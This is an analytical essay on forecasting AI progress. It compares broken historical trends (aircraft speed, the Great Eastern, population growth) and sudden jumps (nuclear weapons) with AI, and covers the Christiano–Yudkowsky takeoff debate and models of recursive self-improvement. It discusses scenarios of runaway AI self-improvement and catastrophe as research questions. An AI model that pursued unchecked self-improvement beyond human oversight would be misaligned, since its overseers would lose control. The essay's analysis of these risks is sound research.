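By the 1970s, people who had wanted faster aircraft could mostly get what they needed in other ways. Grace notes that the first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of August 1957, cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. No bomber could match that speed, and satellites later took over much of the work of reconnaissance aircraft.

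Each doubling of an airliner's speed saves passengers half as much time as the previous one, while the fuel and heat-resistant materials cost more. Crossing 3,500 miles of ocean takes seven hours at 500 mph, three and a half at 1,000 mph, and an hour and three quarters at 2,000 mph. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde carried passengers at about Mach 2 from 1976 until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it.

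The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used this history in his 2014 talk "Web Design: The First 100 Years". He argued that airliners stopped getting faster once they were fast enough for most people, and that computers were approaching the same point. This is a better argument than the usual skyscraper comparison because he identifies a cause and claims that it also applies to computers. But the buyers who matter for AI are its developers, and they have kept buying more computing power, even though most people who use a laptop for email may have little use for a faster chip.

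In a later talk, Cegłowski argued against worrying about superintelligence, partly because such worries resemble the many failed predictions that the world was about to be transformed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers with an example from early aviation. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, rather than because of the physics and engineering, would have lost. MIRI accepts that a claim's resemblance to crankish beliefs is some evidence against it, but thinks this counts for little once one has heard the arguments.

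That is a reasonable answer to the comparison with failed prophecies, but not to the aviation argument in the earlier talk, which was already about costs and benefits. The history of aviation supports MIRI's advice to look at causes, but not any particular conclusion about AI. Extrapolating from the past would have misled a forecaster in 1903, after a long run of failed flying machines, and again in 1965, after a long rise in speeds.

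### The Great Eastern

The SS Great Eastern, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was 211 metres long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat when it was launched in 1858. It could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) estimates how far ahead of its time the ship was. Because no long record of general ship sizes exists, the comparison uses the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is probably a fair substitute, since the largest ship in the world three years before the launch was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

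If the warships' recent growth was exponential, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (weight). The figures are so large because the implied growth rate is only about 0.4% a year, at which a sixfold increase takes four centuries.

But the warship data fit a hyperbola better. Tonnage $S$ in year $t$ is roughly

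$$S = \left(\frac{1}{ct + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants chosen to fit the data. This means that $1/S^3$ falls in a straight line, and it reaches zero, making the ship infinitely large, in about 1869. On this curve the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead in tonnage, and the equivalent figure for displacement is 13. No ship launched in 1858 could have been much further ahead, because the curve allows for ships of any size by the time it reaches infinity. The hyperbola removes the surprise of the Great Eastern only by predicting something impossible a decade later. AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years in the warship record when it uses the hyperbola, against eleven in tonnage when it uses the usual method, but has no explanation for why ships would grow hyperbolically.

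Later ships fit neither curve well. Nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, one with a larger gross tonnage until 1901, or one with room for more passengers until 1913. Iron had made the Great Eastern possible. The Royal Navy's longest wooden frigates, at about 335 feet (102 metres), strained so badly that their seams opened. But the Great Eastern did not attract enough passengers. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000 when its owners had expected $700,000, and they were paying $5,000 a day in interest. According to Grace, the ship apparently never filled its cargo holds, and when a rock tore its hull it was too big for the standard methods of repair. Its owners eventually sold it, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

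Grace wonders whether whatever had been making ships larger also pushed builders towards the asymptote until they hit a new constraint. A simpler explanation is that one celebrated engineer persuaded investors to pay for a ship that the market did not want. Either way, a record set by a single unprofitable project is poor evidence about a trend. If an AI company trained a model far larger than its customers would pay for, the graph of the largest models would jump suddenly and then stay flat for a long time, even if ordinary models had improved steadily.

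### Ships as large as the Moon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the same ship for a joke about forecasting. Alexander (2022), in *Biological anchors*, imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that a ship will do so once it is as large as the Moon. Ships passed 100 metres in length around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, a doubling time of 15 years, which Alexander rounds up to 18 because the Great Eastern was an outlier. He deliberately takes the Moon to be 350 km across, about a tenth of its true size. Ships then have to grow by a factor of

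$$\frac{350{,}000}{200} = 1{,}750 \approx 2^{10.8}$$

and 10.8 doublings at 18 years each lead to 2052.

Correcting the size of the Moon moves the date only to about 2112, because a tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings. Large errors in the target have little effect on the date an exponential forecast gives, which can make the forecast look robust. But correcting the target would not help the scientist, because making a ship bigger does not bring it any closer to leaving the Earth. That took rockets, and size had little to do with developing them. The extrapolation also failed as a forecast of ship size. The tanker Seawise Giant, the longest ship of the twentieth century, was 458 metres long, little more than twice the length of the Great Eastern.

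Alexander was illustrating an objection to a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train an AI system comparable to the human brain. Its median date was also 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had made the objection using a real example. As Alexander recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Computers reached that power in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not follow.

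Still, computation turned out to be much more relevant to AI than a ship's length is to space travel. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with getting the importance of scale right and predicting the present AI boom, although its date in the 2050s now looks too late. The Moon-ship example is therefore a good way to test a forecast, but it doesn't refute forecasts based on computing power. For instance, a forecaster who extends METR's time horizon needs a reason to think that a system with a one-year horizon on METR's kind of task could also do a year of ordinary research.

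### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

For population, the forecasters chose the right quantity and could plausibly explain its growth. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The exact day was partly a joke (it was also von Foerster's birthday), but the formula was a serious fit to the data.

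Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that the fit used 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958 and a growth equation of the form

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+k}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $a_0$ is a constant. If $k$ were zero, the population would grow exponentially. The best fit put $k$ at about 1, which means that the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the population, so that twice as many people grow twice as fast in percentage terms. One explanation is that more people make more inventions, and the inventions allow the Earth to feed more people. Solving the equation with the fitted values gives

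$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. Since the exponent is nearly 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time to 2026.87 halves. The last column below is the yearly growth rate that the formula requires, which is $0.99/(2026.87 - t)$.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
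| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% a year |

The population kept up with the formula for more than thirty years, although popular accounts often say that the formula stopped working as soon as it appeared. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms points out that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

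The trend had broken long before that, however. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, while the formula required it to keep speeding up. By the mid-1970s growth had fallen below the required rate. The total stayed above the formula's prediction for another two decades only because it had started above it and had grown faster than required until then. A check of the growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner than a check of the total, for which the formula was still accurate about twenty years after the process behind it had changed.

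Some break was biologically inevitable, because by about 2002 the formula required growth of 4% a year, close to the most that any country has sustained through births alone. But this does not show how the break would come. In 1960 the public argument was largely about food. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* noted that food production in advanced countries was comfortably outpacing population, but reported von Foerster's view that this would not save them. A year after American regulators approved the contraceptive pill, Stine, who included population among his rising curves, wrote that starvation, birth control and mass destruction were "apparently not in the cards".

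The curve broke because fertility fell. Couples chose to have smaller families, even though they could have fed larger ones, as more children survived, more women went to school and took paid work, and contraception spread. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024. More people still produced more inventions and more food, but more food no longer led to more children. In their 2024 revision, United Nations demographers projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. The world's population was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

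### How the three cases compare

Each of the three records closely fits a curve that rises faster than an exponential and reaches infinity in a specific year: 1869 for warships, 1982 for speed and 2026 for population. All three curves were certain to fail as forecasts, and the quantities fell below them before reaching any absolute physical limit. Governments and airlines didn't buy faster aircraft, shipowners didn't order another Great Eastern, and parents had fewer children. Forecasters could not have seen those decisions in the earlier data.

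The cases are not equally relevant to AI, though. Stine's curve had no single process behind it, so its failure mainly counts against forecasts that rely on an unknown successor technology arriving on time. The Great Eastern shows the danger of reading a trend from one extraordinary record-holder. Population is the closest parallel to recursive self-improvement, because its growth fed on itself. The philosopher David Thorstad cites it in arguing against forecasts of an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI systems). Such a feedback loop can run for centuries and still stop when one part of it fails. The corresponding questions for AI are whether better systems will keep producing research that improves the next systems, and whether companies will keep reinvesting the gains in that research.

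These failures count for less against extrapolations of METR's time horizon or Epoch's index. Those extrapolations assume exponential or linear growth, which never reaches infinity, so there is no date by which they must fail. A hyperbolic forecast can also be wrong about infinity but right that much growth is still to come. The world's population is now about 2.75 times what it was when von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula. Someone worried about AI could accept that a trend will eventually break and still fear that it may become dangerous first.

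## Nuclear weapons as a sudden break in a trend

Trends can also break upwards, as the power of explosives did in 1945, so extrapolating a smooth trend in AI may underestimate future progress. Grace (2015) explained that AI's recent rate of improvement helps to predict when it will reach human level if existing processes continue, but is much less informative if AI gets there in a jump.

### The size of the jump

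The usual measure of an explosive's power is its relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. Grace reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from a factor of 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. It weighed a little under 5 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* notes that this comparison slightly understates the change, because Fat Man's weight includes the whole bomb while the older figures cover only the explosive.

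To convert the jump into years of progress, a forecaster has to decide what the old trend was. A fourfold rise in a thousand years could be exponential growth that doubles every 500 years. On that assumption, going from 2 to 4,500 takes

$$500 \times \log_2\left(\frac{4500}{2}\right) \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}$$

It could also be a straight line that gains 1.5 every thousand years, in which case the same step takes

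$$\frac{4500 - 2}{0.0015} \approx 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts treats the trend as exponential and gets about 7,000 years, because it uses less rounded figures (0.5 in about the year 800 and 1.85 in 1942). Hyperbolas through the same two points give far fewer years.

| Assumed pattern for effectiveness $E$ | Time from 2 to 4,500 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | about 3 million years |
| Exponential | about 5,600 years |
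| Hyperbola like the population formula ($1/E$ falls steadily) | about 330 years |
| Hyperbola like the warships' ($1/E^3$ falls steadily) | about 16 years |

Like the Great Eastern, the bomb appears almost on schedule when measured against the last curve, but that curve reaches infinity in about 1961, and nobody before 1945 had a reason to choose it. A discontinuity is a gap between a record and what someone expected, so its size depends partly on the expectation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about the world economy, whose growth over ten thousand years fits a single hyperbola even though the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden jump on that scale. Likewise, a model with eight times the METR time horizon of the previous year's best is on schedule if the horizon doubles every four months, but nine months early if it doubles every seven.

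The bomb also began a period of much faster growth in explosive power. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT by 1960. That is a doubling about every 18 months after 1945, compared with one every 500 years before.

Measured by cost per ton of TNT equivalent, there may have been no jump at all. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton to make, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 if development costs are spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. This is weak evidence, since the price of the bomb comes from an anecdote and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A commenter on Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* objects that cost per ton does not capture the change in what it took to destroy a city, which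 was a bombing campaign before 1945 and one successful mission afterward.

### AI Impacts' search for other jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for similar breaks in other technologies. Grace's 2020 summary covers 37 trends, though the project's main page counts 38. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures on which each technology might have jumped, and kept those for which they could find data.

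At each new data point, a researcher judged whether the record so far was linear or exponential and calculated its average rate of growth. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the new gain would have taken at that rate, minus the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stands at 600, has been growing by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later:

$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95 \text{ years}$$

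Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once does not count as a discontinuity. The researchers recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged, without a statistical test, that it clearly departed from an established trend.

Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' calculations.

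| Event | Record | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
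| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | about 130 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor (YBCO), 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | about 140 |

Five other events produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, some pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events were ahead of the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to make this clearly remarkable.

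The ten large jumps have little in common. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten civilians and gave up accuracy and payload for range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

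Two of the jumps came from trends already under way in other records. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but at first none could cross the Atlantic, so they didn't count towards the record for crossing it. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 mph and, with enough range, would have been only six years ahead of the liners. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed non-stop in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace argues that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the R-7's jump, because a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. An AI skill could follow the same pattern if it is worthless below some level of reliability and models have been approaching that level for years.

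Many famous inventions did not produce a jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling quickly when penicillin arrived. Neither of the study's two AI trends contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

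### Why the study does not give a base rate

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it examined. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed abrupt, and the investigation says its results give at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The 32% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of such a jump in AI.

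Whether a technology jumped can also depend on which measure a researcher picks. Four of the ten large events come from three closely related records for crossing the Atlantic. The atomic bomb counts as a jump because the study included explosive power by weight, and it probably would not have counted if the study had included only cost. AI Impacts left out obviously contrived measures, but nobody has a full list of reasonable ones from which to draw a fair sample.

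Even the study's averages are hard to apply. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, and about 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind. Suppose a series of AI scores gains ten new records a year for ten years. The yearly rate implies about a 1% chance of a large jump, while the rate per data point implies about 76%. The two estimates differ so much because many of the historical trends cover centuries but contain only a handful of records.

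Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them almost impossible to find in a fast trend. The atomic bomb's jump was about 11 doublings. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, 11 doublings equal less than four years of progress. A model that made a jump of that size overnight, taking the horizon from one hour to a working year, would fall below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. The lack of a discontinuity in the chess and image-recognition records is therefore evidence only against enormous jumps.

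The study is more useful for showing where jumps tend to occur. AI Impacts found that trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, counting the less clear ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7. METR's horizon and Epoch's index are meant to measure overall performance, so on this evidence they should be smoother than a record of one narrow skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Grace also found that 15 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

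### What caused the jump in explosives

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain why they were such an abrupt advance. One is that they used a new physical phenomenon. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release energy from the nucleus. Grace (2015) compares the energy stored in various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million. Hydrogen, the best chemical fuel in her table, holds 142, and tritium, the weakest nuclear source, more than 580,000. Because there is almost nothing between the two, even a very inefficient nuclear weapon could be far better than any chemical one. Fat Man released only about one four-thousandth of the energy that its weight in uranium could have supplied.

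Grace concludes that this gap "has no obvious analog in AI". Researchers may discover a far better way to train models, but they know of no similar gap between kinds of intelligence. The models on METR's chart have time horizons ranging from minutes to many hours, with many in between.

But a better source of energy does not always produce a jump. Jet-powered cars could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, yet the first ones to take the land speed record beat it only narrowly and then improved quickly. Grace attributes the difference to a threshold in nuclear weapons. Below a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, the chain reaction dies out without a nuclear explosion, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and improve it.

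A commenter on her post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett, a later battlefield weapon, had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kg, so it was roughly 400 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. A nuclear explosion can therefore be small, but it doesn't follow that the first nuclear explosive could have been only slightly better than a chemical one.

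In a post a month earlier, Grace had played down the importance of the threshold. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily more powerful over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Her two posts are compatible if the threshold explains why there was a single step instead of several very steep ones. The closest equivalent for AI would be a point beyond which systems can keep improving themselves without human help. Whether such a point exists depends on how AI research works and can't be inferred from the history of explosives.

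Heavy spending seems to have affected the date of the jump more than its size. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. About half went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, which saved time, and other countries later built bombs for much less. AI companies also spend huge sums, but they have raised their spending over many generations of models and could test and sell each one, which should make the gains more gradual.

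Late understanding mattered because the bomb was worth building at enormous cost almost as soon as physicists thought it possible. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that no one had earlier considered such an investment and rejected it. AI is different because researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s and companies quickly try promising ideas. They can still overlook some ideas, and in 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 surprised many people who had dismissed the idea that larger networks would keep improving. But once developers took that idea seriously, they could use it gradually, by training successively larger models.

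### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether the bomb is an exception

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the best-known dispute over whether AI progress will jump suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects smaller versions of a large change to come first, because anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and people would have wanted that too. He predicts that world output, which now doubles in about 25 years, will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. People would then see the change coming and have time to test weaker systems, though he gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

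Yudkowsky thinks the decisive step can be abrupt, and nuclear weapons are one of his main examples. The Hiroshima bomb was not a scaled-up version of an earlier bomb, and no slightly worse nuclear weapon came before it as a warning. He also points to human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could suddenly improve that ability. He expects AI companies, which are deliberately trying to make their systems useful, to find such improvements as soon as they become available.

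Christiano largely concedes the case of nuclear weapons. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he calls the arguments for a discontinuity there "much stronger than any other technology". There are only a few kinds of energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Energy density matters a great deal in war, and a chain reaction makes it hard to build a cheaper bomb by making it weaker or less reliable. He therefore draws no strong prediction about this case from his general expectation of gradual progress. Even so, he estimates that the weapons took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

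This is a fair defence, because his reasons for the exception come from physics and engineering and he can check whether they apply to AI. But a forecaster in 1935 would not have had all of those reasons. Someone who extended the record of explosives that year, confident that weaker versions come first, would have been badly wrong within a decade, because nobody had yet made the discovery that nuclear weapons depended on. Yudkowsky can say that AI forecasters may be in the same position. That shows a jump is possible, but to show that one is likely, he needs evidence of a gap or threshold in AI. Astral Codex Ten makes much the same complaint about his view of self-improvement.

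A commenter on Christiano's post argues that even the bomb was less abrupt than it looks, and that it would have arrived more suddenly if refining uranium and plutonium had not required years of work on an industrial scale. The reply is that the material accumulated gradually but the explosive power did not, since half the material needed for a bomb could not destroy half a city. Someone inside the Manhattan Project who knew how much material the factories were producing and how much each bomb needed could have forecast the date of the first test quite well. They could not have done so from the record of past explosions. This is a reason to track AI inputs such as computing power as well as test scores, though nobody knows how much of any input a decisive ability would require.

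The slow production of material also delayed the bomb's effects after 1945. The United States still had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948, and another commenter doubts that its slow bombers could have delivered enough of them to defeat the Soviet Union. The same commenter thinks AI's effects could be more abrupt because developers can copy software almost instantly. Developers can copy a model that quickly, but each running copy still needs chips and electricity.

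The two men also disagree about what can be inferred from a smooth graph. Yudkowsky accepts that some measure will probably rise smoothly all the way to a catastrophe. Language models, for example, got steadily better at predicting the next word in a standard set of texts, but nobody could tell from the scores when a model would be able to write a usable program. Christiano replies that Yudkowsky should name a measure he cares about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano will predict gradual change in that too. Because the measure is chosen beforehand rather than afterwards, the outcome could show that Christiano is wrong.

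Christiano argues that some past jumps happened because few people were working on the problem. He thinks DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo leapt ahead of its rivals in 2016 because too few people had been working on Go to make the intermediate advances. He expected fewer such leaps once investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Companies now spend on that scale, and the public record on Epoch's index fits his view fairly well, since it shows steady progress apart from a possible jump with Mythos.

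Yudkowsky and Christiano also bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within a few years. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so progress was faster than Christiano had expected. But a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before, which fits Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

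In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares describe the disagreement as being about where improvement comes from. Existing systems may keep improving along their current curves, or new ones may appear on much steeper curves, as aircraft did when they overtook ocean liners. Outsiders can see a new system's curve only if its developers publish it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that AlphaGo may have improved in small steps inside DeepMind while the public saw only a sudden victory. AI companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the public could see a jump where the developers had seen months of ordinary progress.

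## The nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI

People also compare AI with a nuclear chain reaction. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's comparison is about a single pile of uranium, which does very little until it reaches a certain size and then sustains a reaction by itself. This comparison has little to do with how much more powerful atomic bombs were than TNT. Conventional explosives also work by chain reaction, so the chain reaction does not explain the difference in power. Someone could think that sudden jumps in technological records are rare and still expect AI to behave like the pile.

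### How a pile becomes critical

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a generation contains $n_0$ neutrons, then $g$ generations later there are

$$n = n_0 k^g$$

The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. Small differences in $k$ matter a great deal because there are so many generations. Starting from 100 neutrons, a thousand generations leave none at a $k$ of 0.99 and about two million at 1.01.

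Uranium nuclei also split spontaneously, which gives a real pile a steady trickle of new neutrons. Each one starts a chain that averages $1 + k + k^2 + \dots = 1/(1-k)$ neutrons in total, which is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when $k$ is 0.99. A pile below the threshold therefore settles at a steady level of radioactivity, and that level rises ever more steeply as $k$ approaches 1.

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first pile to pass that threshold, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the pile contained 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept $k$ below 1. On 2 December Fermi ordered the last rod pulled out another twelve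 inches and announced that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing. With $k$ at only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times, before Fermi shut the pile down.

The two-minute doubling time depended on a small minority of neutrons. At a $k$ of 1.0006, doubling takes $\ln 2 / 0.0006$, or about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons in a graphite pile live for only about a thousandth of a second, and if all of them were that short-lived, the radioactivity would have doubled roughly every second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons are released an average of about 13 seconds later, when fragments of split nuclei decay. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to nearly a tenth of a second, so 1,155 generations take about a minute and a half, close to what Fermi's team measured.

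As long as $k$ exceeds 1 by less than 0.65%, the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, and people have time to push the rods back in. Above that margin the reaction no longer has to wait for them, and its power can multiply much faster than anyone could respond. Physicists call this prompt criticality. (A reactor that reaches it can blow itself apart, though with far less force than an atomic bomb.)

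### What Yudkowsky takes from the pile

In an essay from the mid-2000s, Yudkowsky compared the neutrons in a chain reaction to improvements an AI makes to itself. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, the process dies out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, it keeps going. Fermi's team had added uranium and graphite steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed abruptly. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might similarly make a huge jump in intelligence after crossing some threshold, even if its developers had been improving it at a constant pace. Physicists had also spent years learning about fission, while the reaction multiplied within minutes. The speed of AI research before the threshold might therefore be a poor guide to how fast the AI improves after it.

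Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement draws a further lesson about safety from Chicago Pile-1, a reactor that stood in the middle of a city with no containment building. It did no harm because Fermi understood the reaction well enough to stop short of the 0.65% margin. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands AI nearly that well. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were. That bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert. If Anyone Builds It also answers the objection that every self-reinforcing process must run into a limit by pointing out that a bullet's speed is limited too, yet it still pierces skin.

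That reply is correct, but it leaves open where the limit for AI lies. AI might share the pile's mechanism, but the pile provides no estimate of $k$ for AI. Fermi's team could calculate $k$ for uranium from measurements of how many neutrons each fission released and how many the graphite absorbed, but no one has comparable measurements of how AI improvements lead to further ones. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open problem and called it the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Economists who study research already had an equation for it.

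### When AI research would sustain itself

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling $A$ halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If $L$ is the number of researchers, the rate of improvement is

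$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra progress comes from more researchers working at the same time. It is usually less than 1, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

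With a fixed number of researchers and a positive $\beta$, growth slows as $A$ rises. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. In suitable units $L = A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if the returns parameter $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. When $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. When $r$ is less than 1, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last.

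The table shows what this means if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| $r$ | $\beta$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 26 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 6 months | 7.5 years |

AI progress is much less sensitive to its threshold than a pile is. In a pile with $k$ below 1, the reaction dies out once the supply of new neutrons stops, because the old ones are absorbed or escape. Using an algorithm to find a better one does not use it up, so progress with $r$ below 1 continues, only more slowly. In every row of the table, AI algorithms become about a thousand times more efficient, and crossing the threshold shortens the wait from 15 years to 7.5. In the last row, the formula reaches infinity, but only after about 15 years. An $r$ of 0.8 should not by itself reassure people who worry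 about what AI could do at a thousand times today's efficiency, and an $r$ slightly above 1 need not mean an overnight explosion.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a closer counterpart of $k$. His reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of further research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and other obstacles in the development process, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, an extra gain is amplified from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$, so fast progress is not in itself evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A loop that has only just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary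 progress for some time.

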